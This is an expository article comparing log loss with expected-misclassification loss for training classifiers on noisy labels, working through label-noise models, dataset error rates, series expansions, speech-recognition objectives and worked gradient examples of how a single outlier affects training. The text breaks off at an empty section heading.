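# Log loss, expected-misclassification loss and the influence of outliers when training on noisy data

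## The two losses and the kinds of noise in question

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Each training example pairs an input with a recorded label. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them so that the network's predictions come to agree with the labels.

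In training, the loss function measures how much a model's predictions disagree with the recorded labels. The usual choice is log loss, which grows without limit as the probability the model gives to the recorded label approaches zero. A less common alternative, expected-misclassification loss, never exceeds 1. The choice may matter a good deal when some recorded labels are wrong, because a good model should give a wrong label almost no probability.

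### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses the standard name for these scores, logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns a set of logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A class's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero but never zero, because exponentials are always positive.

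With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function. Let m be the margin, the logit of the recorded label minus the logit of the other class. The label probability p, meaning the probability the model gives to the recorded label whether or not that label is right, is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A margin of 0 gives p = 0.5. A margin of −4.6 gives about 0.01, and −13.8 gives about one in a million.

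### What training does with a loss

A loss function takes the model's prediction for one example and the recorded label, and returns a number that is larger when the match is worse. The goal of training is to lower the average of this number. Ideally the average would cover every input the classifier might meet, and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call that average the risk. Nobody knows the full population, so in practice one minimises the average over the N training examples instead, which is usually called empirical risk minimisation (*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, 2025).

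For a fixed training set, the average loss depends only on the weights. One can picture it as a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the average loss there. This landscape is the error surface. Gradient descent is a way of walking down it. Lecturers at Wellesley College explain it with a hiker in a river canyon who looks around in every direction, finds the steepest way down and goes that way. In symbols, each step replaces the weights w by

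w − η × (slope of the average loss at w)

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Most training runs use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

The training loss is an average over examples, so its slope is the average of their slopes. Each example therefore pushes the weights in the direction that would lower its own loss fastest, and the loss function determines how hard. For log loss, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives that the slope in each logit is the predicted probability minus the recorded value, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the third class in the example above is the recorded one, the three slopes are 0.705, 0.259 and −0.965, so a step downhill raises the third logit and lowers the other two.

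### Four losses and their many names

Log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Expected-misclassification loss is 1 − p, the chance that a label drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities would differ from the recorded one.

Squared loss on probabilities is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, written as a list of zeros and a single one. This equals 1 − 2p plus the sum of the squares of all the predicted probabilities, where p is the probability predicted for the recorded label. With more than two classes, the loss therefore depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability as well as on p. Its largest possible value is 2.

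The 0–1 loss is a cruder measure that corresponds to what most people mean by accuracy. It is 0 if the model's most probable class matches the recorded label and 1 if it does not. Gradient descent cannot use it directly because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which class is most probable, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The table gives all four for a two-class problem.

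| Label probability p | Log loss | Expected-misclassification loss | Squared loss on probabilities | 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.99 | 1.960 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 13.816 | 0.999999 | 1.999996 | 1 |

Between the last two rows the label probability falls by a factor of ten thousand. Log loss triples. The other three hardly move.

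Each of these losses has several names. Log loss is also called cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood. In two-class problems, people often write it in terms of the margin m, as ln(1 + exp(−m)), and call it logistic loss; *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss* (2023) treats that name and cross-entropy as synonyms. Expected-misclassification loss is also called expectation loss, L1 loss on probabilities, and mean absolute error (MAE). Ghosh and colleagues define MAE as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot encoding of the recorded label. This equals 2 − 2p, twice the quantity in the table. The factor of 2 rescales the loss without moving the location of its minimum. Squared loss on probabilities is called the Brier score in weather forecasting and often mean squared error in machine-learning papers.

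Some authors also apply L1 or squared loss to the raw logits, without softmax. These losses behave differently, and the bounds in the table do not hold for them.

### The claim

Janocha and Czarnecki (2016) compared twelve losses in *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification*, complaining that nearly everyone used log loss. They claim that under log loss, a single heavily misclassified point, meaning one whose label the model gives a probability close to zero, has an "enormous impact" on the overall error surface. They call its impact minor under the two expectation losses, which are expected-misclassification loss and squared loss on probabilities.

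Janocha and Czarnecki offered the claim to explain why networks trained with the expectation losses kept their accuracy better when random noise was added to the input images. They did not measure how one point affects an error surface. They then reported analogous results for networks trained on wrong labels. But noise in an image and an error in a label are different disturbances, so an explanation that fits one need not fit the other.

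### Wrong labels, damaged inputs, extreme inputs and rare ones

People use "noise" and "outlier" for at least four things that can leave an example with a low label probability.

The simplest kind of noise is a wrong label on an intact input. For example, ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used for over a decade to compare image classifiers, labels one picture of a suspension bridge as a pier. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) includes this picture among the errors it reports.

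A corrupted input, by contrast, has the right label but has been degraded by something like blur, sensor noise, heavy compression, or a missing entry in a table of records. A blurred photo of a dog is still correctly labelled "dog". But corruption can lead to a wrong label if the labeller sees only the degraded version. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) builds datasets this way, corrupting clean inputs step by step and using a pool of classifiers to label the results. In one example, noise thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until the open top closes and the digit looks like a 9. In another, reduced contrast hides a dog's fur and snout, leaving a silhouette that could also be a black cat's.

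An input can also be extreme but correct, such as the income of a customer who really does earn a thousand times the median. Such a point has high leverage, meaning that it lies far from the other inputs and can pull a fitted model towards itself. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) works out the effect for logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, fitted in the usual way by minimising log loss. An input far out on the wrong side of the boundary has a large influence on the weights, and that influence has no upper limit as the input moves further away. Switching the label of a fixed input has only a bounded influence. This gives some reason to doubt the word "enormous", because at least in this simple model, a wrong label can do unlimited damage only if its input is also extreme.

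The last kind consists of correct examples that are merely rare or that the model has not learned yet, such as a familiar object from an odd angle or an unusual breed. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes these atypical examples from outliers. It defines an outlier as an input outside the range that the data source produces, like a photograph of a cat in a collection of handwritten digits. An atypical example lies within that range, but in a part where examples are sparse. In practice, one may want to remove outliers but collect more atypical examples.

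Which examples count as "not learned yet" also changes during training. At the start of training on ImageNet, a network with roughly equal logits gives every label a probability of about 0.001, so by that standard nearly the whole dataset is heavily misclassified.

Log loss and expected-misclassification loss both depend only on p. Under either loss, a mislabelled photograph and a rare but correctly labelled one therefore add the same amount to the average if the model gives their labels the same probability.

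### Three models of how labels go wrong

To study wrong labels, researchers need a rule for how the errors arise. Most theory and many experiments use uniform label noise, also called symmetric noise. With K classes and noise rate η, each example keeps its true label with probability 1 − η and otherwise receives one of the K − 1 other labels, all equally likely:

P(recorded label = j | true label = i) = η / (K − 1) for every j other than i

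With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a picture of a car keeps the label "car" 60% of the time and gets each of the nine wrong labels about 4.4% of the time.

In practice, some mistakes are more common than others; people confuse cars with trucks more often than with dogs, for example. Class-dependent noise, which many papers call class-conditional or asymmetric, represents these differences with a K × K table of probabilities, one for each pair of true and recorded labels. Under this model, every car still has the same chance of getting each wrong label. Under input-dependent (or "instance-dependent") noise, the chance of an error also depends on the input, so a distant car in fog is more likely to be mislabeled than one in full view. Ghosh and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, simple non-uniform noise, in which the error rate varies from input to input but all the wrong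 labels are equally likely.

Input-dependent noise is the most realistic of these and the hardest to handle, since the errors cluster on examples that are already difficult. It also affects which methods work. Islam and colleagues found that Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed under corruption-driven noise in ways they did not at comparable rates of noise from fallible labellers. A result for uniform noise therefore may not hold for a real dataset with the same share of errors.

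### How many labels are wrong

That share varies widely. Volkov and colleagues had a trained team relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the help of suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes and so could have no correct label. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and for those a single label is often an arbitrary choice. Volkov and colleagues relabeled only the validation set, which researchers use for testing, and make no claim about the much larger training set.

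Error rates of this kind depend on who checks the labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) excludes images whose new annotation was uncertain and gets 11.1% from the same data, but 15.7% from an earlier relabelling by other people. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. For the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Guo finds an error rate of 0.8%, counting a label as wrong when most human voters preferred another class.

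Tightly controlled collection can lower the rate further. *ICONIC-444* (2026) presents a set of 3.1 million images in 444 classes. Outside inspectors checked 63,936 of them and found 25 with unexpected objects, or about 0.04%. They could have missed confusions between look-alike classes such as grain varieties, though the paper describes such mix-ups as extremely rare.

BIRD, a dataset for training language models to turn questions into database queries, is at the other end. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 randomly chosen training examples by hand and had to correct 372 of them, or 62%. Queries are harder to get right than class names, which probably explains part of the gap. But BIRD's errors are in the training data, where they affect the loss being minimized.

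In ImageNet's validation set, a very low label probability often points to a wrong label. Guo ran 66 public classifiers on the images and examined the 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Among those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled single-object images in which no model named a class that was present. Selecting the 1,892 images with the lowest average label probability instead gave nearly the same result, with 58% wrong labels.

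Misclassification by a single classifier is a much weaker sign that a label is wrong. One standard network misclassified a quarter of the images, and only 28% of those had a wrong label. A training method that reduced the influence of every example such a network misclassifies would mostly affect correctly labeled ones.

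## All labels right or most labels right: what each loss measures

Log loss and expected-misclassification loss both fall as the label probability p rises, so they rank predictions on a single training example the same way. Their rankings can differ only when a model has to do worse on one example to do better on another. Janocha and Czarnecki base their claim about outliers on what each loss measures over a whole training set. Log loss reflects the probability of getting every label right, while expected-misclassification loss reflects the expected number of wrong labels.

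### One random label per example

Take a model's predictions for N training examples and draw one label at random for each, using the predicted probabilities. If the draws are independent, the chance that all of them match the recorded labels is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

−ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N) = (−ln p₁) + (−ln p₂) + … + (−ln p_N)

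The right-hand side is the total log loss, so minimising it maximises the chance that the model predicts every training label correctly. With three examples at p = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, that chance is 0.36 and the total log loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02.

Janocha and Czarnecki derive the 2 − 2p formula for L1 loss on probabilities in what they call Proposition 1. Let p_j be the predicted probability of class j, and let y_j be 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other. The recorded class contributes 1 − p to the loss, and each other class contributes its own probability:

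sum of |p_j − y_j| = (1 − p) + (total probability of the other classes)

= (1 − p) + (1 − p)

= 2 − 2p

The second line follows because the probabilities add up to 1. The average L1 loss is therefore twice the expected share of drawn labels that are wrong. In the three-example case, the expected number of wrong labels is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8 out of three. This holds even if the draws are not independent, because expected counts add regardless.

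Squared loss on probabilities also contains −2p, plus the sum of the squares of all the predicted probabilities. That sum is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one class and 1/K when it spreads its probability evenly over K classes. Apart from a constant, squared loss is therefore twice the expected misclassification plus a penalty for concentrated predictions. Suppose two models predict (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for three classes, and the first class is the recorded one. Both have an expected misclassification of 0.5, but their squared losses are 0.5 and 0.375.

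Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, point out that the penalty in squared loss does not depend on the recorded label, and that removing it leaves a loss equivalent to MAE. But the penalty makes squared loss a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Log loss is also proper, according to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023).

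### Geometric and arithmetic means

The same contrast can be put in terms of averages. The arithmetic mean of N numbers is their sum divided by N, and the geometric mean is the Nth root of their product. Dividing the total log loss by N and undoing the logarithm gives

exp(−average log loss) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

which is the geometric mean of the label probabilities. The average expected-misclassification loss is 1 minus their arithmetic mean.

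A value near zero lowers the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. For label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the arithmetic mean is 0.5. If the smaller probability falls to 0.001, the geometric mean falls to 0.03 and the arithmetic mean to 0.45. At 0.00001, the geometric mean is 0.003, while the arithmetic mean is still about 0.45.

*Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses both means to assess image classifiers. It calls the arithmetic mean "decisiveness" and notes that this mean is relatively insensitive to probabilities near zero.

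Whether that insensitivity is a strength depends on the data. *Reduced Perplexity* (2016) argues for the geometric mean as the measure of a forecaster's accuracy. It criticizes squared loss for discounting the differences between small probabilities and so tending to produce over-confident forecasts. If an event happened, a forecaster who gave it one chance in a million did much worse than one who gave it one in a thousand. But if the record is wrong and the event never happened, the first forecaster was more accurate, and log loss still gives that forecaster the larger penalty.

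### One bad point among a hundred

Suppose a two-class model assigns probability 0.99 to the labels of 99 training examples and 0.000001 to the label of the hundredth, perhaps because someone mislabelled it. Each of the 99 has a log loss of 0.01005, for a total of 0.995. The outlier has a log loss of 13.816, or about 93% of the total for all 100 examples. Under expected-misclassification loss, the 99 add up to 0.99 and the outlier contributes almost exactly 1, or about 50% of the total.

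If the outlier's label probability p falls further, to one in a trillion, its share of the log loss rises to 96.5%, approaching 100% as p goes to zero, while its share of the expected misclassification stays the same. If labels are drawn at random from the predicted probabilities, the outlier cuts the chance of getting every label right from 37% to less than one in two million, but raises the expected number of wrong labels only from 0.99 to 1.99.

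Half of the total is still a lot for one point in a hundred. The table shows how heavily that share depends on how well the model fits the other 99 points, with the outlier fixed at p = 0.000001.

| Label probability of the other 99 points | Outlier's share of log loss | Outlier's share of expected misclassification | Outlier's share of squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
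| 0.5 | 16.8% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.99 | 93.3% | 50.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | over 99.99% |

A bounded loss on an outlier can therefore still be a large share of the total. Once the model fits everything else almost perfectly, nearly all the expected errors are on the outlier, whatever the loss. In the third row, the outlier makes up a larger share of squared loss than of log loss, which is surprising because Janocha and Czarnecki count squared loss among the losses that limit an outlier's impact. The share is larger because squaring shrinks the small losses of the well-fitted points even more than it limits the outlier's large loss.

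The bound on expected-misclassification loss does limit how much the model can gain by giving slightly more probability to the outlier's label. Doubling that probability from one in a million to two in a million lowers the total log loss by ln 2, or 0.69, because log loss depends on the proportional change in p. Raising the label's probability from 0.99 to 0.997 on each of the other 99 points lowers it by about the same amount. Expected-misclassification loss depends on the absolute change in p, so the improvement on the 99 points still lowers it by 0.69, but the doubling lowers it by only 0.000001.

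This is more relevant to training than the outlier's share of the total loss, because gradient descent uses the slope of the error surface, not its height.

### Log loss as a sum over repeated draws

Expected-misclassification loss is also the first term of an infinite series for log loss. The derivation starts from the geometric series, which holds for any u from 0 up to but not including 1:

1 / (1 − u) = 1 + u + u² + u³ + …

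Integrating both sides from 0 to u gives

−ln(1 − u) = u + u²/2 + u³/3 + …

and setting u = 1 − p gives

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Feng, Shu and colleagues (2020) derive the same formula in *Can Cross Entropy Loss Be Robust to Label Noise?* by expanding the logarithm around p = 1.

One random draw misses the recorded label with probability 1 − p, so k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. Log loss is the chance that one draw misses, plus half the chance that two draws both miss, plus a third of the chance that three all miss, and so on. Expected-misclassification loss is only the first term, the chance that one draw misses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same interpretation to language models that make several attempts at a problem.

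The later terms hardly matter for a well-fitted example. At p = 0.99, the first term makes up 99.5% of the log loss. Its share falls to 72% at p = 0.5, 21% at p = 0.01 and 7% at p = 0.000001, where it takes about 560 terms to reach half of the log loss.

No single term in the sum for log loss can exceed 1, but log loss is unbounded because, as p approaches zero, the terms approach 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Feng and colleagues show that the loss is bounded if the sum stops after a fixed number of terms. The bound is 1.5 with two terms and about 2.9 with ten.

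Leng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *PolyLoss*, tested how many terms of the series a network needs in practice. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet and cut the series off at various points. Matching the accuracy of full log loss took more than 600 terms, and raising or lowering the learning rate did not make up for the missing terms.

Leng and colleagues trace this to the early stages of training, when label probabilities are typically close to zero. The slope of the kth term with respect to p has size (1 − p)^(k − 1), so at p = 0.001 the 500th term still has about 60% of the slope of the first. Most of those low probabilities belong to correctly labelled images that the network has yet to learn. Dropping the later terms makes the loss less sensitive to wrong labels, but it also removes much of the gradient that helps the network learn these images.

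### Random draws and best guesses

Expected-misclassification loss is the error rate expected if a classifier draws its class at random from its predicted probabilities. The name can mislead, because in use a classifier normally outputs its most probable class. In a two-class problem, models that give the recorded label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both output that label, so both have a 0–1 loss of zero, but their expected-misclassification losses are 0.49 and 0.01.

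Because of this gap, a model can have a lower expected misclassification than another and still make more mistakes. Log loss can also rank models wrongly, for a different reason. The table compares four models on 100 points from a two-class problem.

| Label probabilities on 100 points | Best guess matches the recorded label | Average log loss | Average expected-misclassification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
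| 0.51 on all | 100% | 0.673 | 0.490 |
| 0.99 on 70, 0.01 on 30 | 70% | 1.389 | 0.304 |
| 0.49 on all | 0% | 0.713 | 0.510 |
| 0.99 on 90, 0.000001 on 10 | 90% | 1.391 | 0.109 |

Of the top two models, the one that makes 30 mistakes has the lower expected-misclassification loss, because the other is only barely right on every point, which reduces this loss very little. Of the bottom two, the one that is wrong every time has the lower log loss, because ten very confident mistakes add more to the total than a hundred narrow ones. If the labels on those ten points are wrong, the fourth model is right about all 100 points, but its log loss is still higher than that of a model that is right about ten.

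Drawing a label at random from the predicted probabilities and choosing the most probable class give more similar results as predictions become more confident. Multiplying every logit by a constant κ greater than 1 leaves the most probable class unchanged but moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1. With κ = 100, a two-class prediction of 0.51 becomes 0.98, and one of 0.49 becomes 0.02. When κ is large, a random draw almost always gives the most probable class, so expected misclassification approaches the ordinary error rate.

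Training can often increase a model's logits, so the two may converge without anyone setting κ. But they may not converge on examples where the model's predictions are uncertain.

### Whole transcripts and single sounds

Speech recognition researchers worked with the same contrast well before Janocha and Czarnecki. A speech recogniser turns a recording into a sequence of words, so its "label" is a whole transcript, one of an enormous number of possible ones. Researchers therefore have to choose the unit to count as right or wrong, which could be the full training set, a sentence, or something smaller such as a word or a phone (a single speech sound).

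The textbook *Discriminative Learning* (2008) sorts the main training methods by whether they aim to get all labels right or most labels right. Maximum mutual information training maximises the sum of the log probabilities of the correct transcripts, which is the same as minimising log loss with each sentence as one example. The textbook describes this as scoring the training set as a single "superstring", which counts as right only if every sentence in it is right.

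Minimum classification error training adds up the probabilities that individual sentences are right. In its simplest form, the loss for a sentence is 1 minus the probability of the correct transcript, the same formula as expected-misclassification loss. Minimum phone error training instead adds up the expected number of correct phones, so a sentence with one mistake gets nearly full credit.

Suppose a recogniser transcribes a 20-word sentence and gets each word right with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The chance of a perfect transcript is 36%, but the expected number of correct words is 19. Now suppose the human transcriber misheard one word, and the recogniser gives the misheard version a probability of one in a million. The chance of matching the human's whole transcript falls to about one in 2.6 million, while the expected number of matching words falls only to 18.05.

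The sentence-level method limits how much a bad transcript can affect the total loss, but it still treats a sentence with one wrong word as entirely wrong. According to *Discriminative Learning*, it tends to concentrate errors in a few sentences so that as many others as possible are entirely correct.

Povey and Woodland (2002), in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, introduced the phone-level method. For each recording, they take an average over the possible transcripts:

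score = sum over transcripts s of P_κ(s) × accuracy(s)

Here accuracy(s) is the number of correct phones in s minus the number of wrongly inserted phones. P_κ(s) is the probability of s after raising the model's scores to the power κ and rescaling them to sum to 1. κ plays the same role as the constant that multiplies the logits. As κ grows, the score approaches the accuracy of the most probable transcript.

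In their conference slides, Povey and Woodland described maximum mutual information training as "sensitive to outliers, e.g. mistranscribed or confusing utterances" and listed lower sensitivity as an advantage of their method. Janocha and Czarnecki made essentially the same claim about neural networks 14 years later.

Povey and Woodland compared the methods on telephone conversations, using the statistical speech models of the time. They started from a baseline trained to make the recorded speech likely given its transcript, without comparing rival transcripts. After training on 265 hours of speech, the baseline got 45.6% of the words in a separate test set wrong. Maximum mutual information training reduced this to 41.4%, and minimum phone error training to 40.8%. With 68 hours of training data, the figures were 46.6%, 43.8% and 43.1%, in the same order.

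To get these results, both methods relied on smoothing, which pulls the model's settings back towards the baseline, most strongly where there is little data. Smoothing lowered the test error of maximum mutual information training by about half a point, but minimum phone error training needed it much more. Without smoothing, in the 68-hour experiment, minimum phone error training cut errors on the training speech from 41.8% to 28.5% but raised the test error to 50.7%, four points worse than the baseline. An additive, error-based objective can evidently still fit the training data too closely. Minimum phone error training also took about eight rounds, compared with four for maximum mutual information training in its original form.

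These results are weak evidence about outliers. The advantage over smoothed maximum mutual information was 0.6 to 0.7 points, and Povey and Woodland did not insert wrong transcripts or measure how much the existing ones contributed. Their method also made two changes at once, replacing the product over sentences with a sum and giving credit for partly correct sentences. They offered another explanation for the gain, which is that training on expected errors puts more weight on speech near the decision boundary, where a small change to the model might fix a mistake.

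Earlier results also count against outliers as the main explanation. *Large Scale Discriminative Training for Speech Recognition* (Woodland and Povey, 2000) acknowledges the argument that maximum mutual information may give too much weight to outlying utterances, but reports that earlier attempts to reduce the weight of training speech far from the decision boundary had not improved recognition.

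## How one badly misclassified point shapes each error surface

Janocha and Czarnecki call the impact of a heavily misclassified point "enormous" under log loss, which could mean its effect on the height of the error surface or on the slope. Training depends on the slope, which one can measure with respect to the label probability, the logits or the weights, and "enormous" describes some of these slopes much better than others.

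### From the height of the surface to its slope

Of the two losses, only log loss is unbounded. They differ even more in their slope with respect to p, the probability the model assigns to the point's label. The slope has size 1/p for log loss and 1 for expected-misclassification loss, so at p = 0.000001 log loss is a million times steeper.

But training doesn't change p directly. It changes the weights, which change the logits, which change p. When p is close to zero, the last of these steps is very weak. Raising the logit of the recorded label by a small amount raises p by only p(1 − p) times that amount. At one in a million, adding 0.1 to the logit takes p to about 1.1 in a million. The slope of the loss in the logit is the product of the two effects:

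log loss: (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

expected-misclassification loss: 1 × p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

Each product is a logit weight, which measures how strongly an example pulls on the logit of its recorded label. For any loss f(p) that falls as p rises, *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the logit weight as −f′(p) × p(1 − p), where f′ is the slope of f with respect to p.

| Label probability p | Slope in p, log loss | Slope in p, expected misclassification | Logit weight, log loss | Logit weight, expected misclassification |
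|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

Log loss is steep when the label's probability p is near zero, but softmax is flat there, and the two effects almost cancel in the gradient with respect to the logit. That gradient is only 1% larger at p = 0.000001 than at p = 0.01, and twice as large as at p = 0.5, so "enormous" exaggerates a badly misclassified point's influence on its logit.

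A point's pull on the model under expected-misclassification loss is largest at p = 0.5 and fades in both directions, so a badly misclassified point pulls about as weakly as a perfectly fitted one. Janocha and Czarnecki prove this in their Proposition 2 but present it as a drawback, because it also slows learning from correctly labelled examples that the model still misclassifies. They explain the loss's robustness by its meaning as an expected error rate, but the weak pull of badly misclassified points explains it more directly.

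Squared loss on probabilities behaves similarly but less symmetrically. The university course notes *Logistic Regression Trained with Different Loss Functions* show that, with two classes, the pull is largest at p = 1/3, and below that the update shrinks as the misclassification gets worse. The notes interpret 1/3 as a "giving up" threshold, below which a wrong label becomes the more likely explanation. This interpretation is generous, because the threshold is the same whether 1% or 40% of the labels are wrong, and at the start of training on a problem with many classes, nearly every correctly labelled example is below it.

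An outlier's share of the gradient can differ greatly from its share of the loss. In the earlier example of 99 points at p = 0.99 and one at 0.000001, the outlier accounts for 93% of the log loss but only about half of the total gradient magnitude with respect to the logits. Under expected-misclassification loss, it accounts for half of the loss but only about a millionth of the total gradient magnitude.

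The last step is from the logits to the weights. A point's pull on a weight is its pull on the logit multiplied by how fast the logit changes with that weight. In a linear classifier such as logistic regression, the logit is a sum of weights times inputs, so this rate is simply the input:

pull on a weight = logit weight × input value

The logit weight is at most 1 under log loss and at most 0.25 under expected-misclassification loss. The input value has no such limit.

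### Why an outlier matters most late in training

A pull of at most 1 can still dominate if the other pulls become small. Suppose that 1,000 points have margin m and one outlier has margin −m, and that all the logits respond equally strongly to the weights. Under log loss, the outlier's pull is e^m times that of any other point, and e^m / 1,000 times their combined pull.

| Margin m | Outlier's pull under log loss | Combined pull of the other 1,000 | Ratio |
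|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 119 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 6.7 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.045 | 22 |

The outlier comes to dominate because the model learns the other points. From the first row to the last, their combined pull falls by a factor of about 11,000, while the outlier's pull only doubles.

Under expected-misclassification loss, the logit weight p(1 − p) is the same at margins −m and m. The outlier therefore has exactly as much influence as any other single point, and the ratio stays at 0.001 throughout.

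For squared loss, the ratio is also e^m / 1,000, the same as for log loss, because squaring shrinks the pull of well-fitted points faster than that of the outlier. Unlike under log loss, the outlier's own pull also fades, to about 0.0002 at m = 10, so the outlier dominates a surface that has become almost flat. Janocha and Czarnecki state that a single point has only a minor impact under both expectation losses. For squared loss, that holds here only in absolute terms.

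An outlier can dominate the slope without changing the predictions. If all 1,001 points share the same input, they share one logit, and training under log loss ends when the outlier's gradient balances the combined gradient of the other 1,000 points, at a margin of m = ln 1,000, or 6.9. The model then gives the majority label a probability of 0.999, which is its share of the recorded labels. The outlier stops the margin from growing further, but the model still classifies the other 1,000 points correctly.

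### One weight and 101 points

A single point can change the predictions only if something multiplies its pull on the model. A model with one weight w illustrates this. It gives an input x the logit w × x, with no intercept, the constant that most linear classifiers add to the logit. The training set has 100 positive points at x = 1 and one negative point at x = c. If c is positive, any positive weight classifies the 100 points correctly and the single point wrongly. The example omits the intercept because it would let the model put its boundary between 1 and c and classify all 101 points correctly.

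The total log loss is

100 × ln(1 + exp(−w)) + ln(1 + exp(cw))

The first term pulls w upwards with a force of 100(1 − p), where p is the label probability of each of the 100 points. The second term pulls w downwards with a force of c times the outlier's logit weight. The best value of w is where the two forces are equal.

| Position c of the negative point | Best weight under log loss | Label probability of the 100 positive points |
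|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 1.39 | 0.800 |
| 60 | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 120 | −0.003 | 0.499 |

At c = 1, the negative point has an ordinary input but the wrong label. Without it, the loss would keep falling as w grew, so there would be no finite best weight. The mislabeled point makes the best weight 4.61, which still gives each of the other points' labels a probability of 0.99.

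At c = 20, the outlier's label has a probability of about one in a trillion at the best w, so its logit weight is almost exactly 1 and its gradient with respect to w has magnitude 20. The gradients of the 100 other points must add up to 20 in the opposite direction, so each has a logit weight of 0.2, or p = 0.8. At c = 60, the model gives the other points' labels a probability barely above 0.5. Beyond c = 100, the outlier makes the best w negative, and the model misclassifies all 100 other points.

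This could be called "enormous", but only if the outlier's input is more than 100 times as large as the others. Even then, the weight falls only slightly below zero. It reaches its minimum of about −0.006 when c is around 230, then returns towards zero as the outlier moves further out. The outlier therefore harms the model mainly by reducing the weight to almost nothing, rather than by making the model confidently wrong.

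Under log loss, the outlier strongly affects the fit because misclassifying it can add far more to the total loss than all the other points combined. With c = 120 and w = 5, the 100 positive points have a combined log loss of 0.67, while the outlier has a log loss of 600. At the same weight, the expected-misclassification loss is 0.67 for the 100 points and 1 for the outlier. That total falls towards 1 as w grows, and no weight brings it below 1. Expected misclassification is lowest when the model classifies all 100 points correctly, however far out the outlier lies.

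Gradient descent may still fail to find that solution. At w = 0, every point has a label probability of 0.5, so every logit weight under expected-misclassification loss is 0.25. The 100 points together contribute +25 to the negative gradient, and an outlier at c = 120 contributes −30. The first step from w = 0 therefore moves w in the wrong direction, as it would under log loss.

The surface has a shallow local minimum, a dip that is not its lowest point, near w = −0.007. The total loss is 50.48 there, 50.50 at zero and 50.52 at the top of the small rise on the positive side. Gradient descent on the average loss settles in the dip with a learning rate of 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, it overshoots, and the second step carries it over the rise to w = 0.19, after which the weight keeps growing.

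Under expected-misclassification loss, the final weight also depends on the starting weight. At w = 1, the model gives the label of the outlier at c = 120 a probability so close to zero that the outlier has almost no effect on the gradient, and training increases the weight. Under log loss from the same start, the outlier contributes a downward gradient of 120 against 27 upward from the other points, and the weight returns to −0.003. Log loss is convex in the weights of a linear classifier, so it has no separate local minima and the final weight does not depend on the start. Expected-misclassification loss limits the outlier's influence much less when the model is untrained than when it already assigns the outlier's label a very low probability.

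### Leverage and influence

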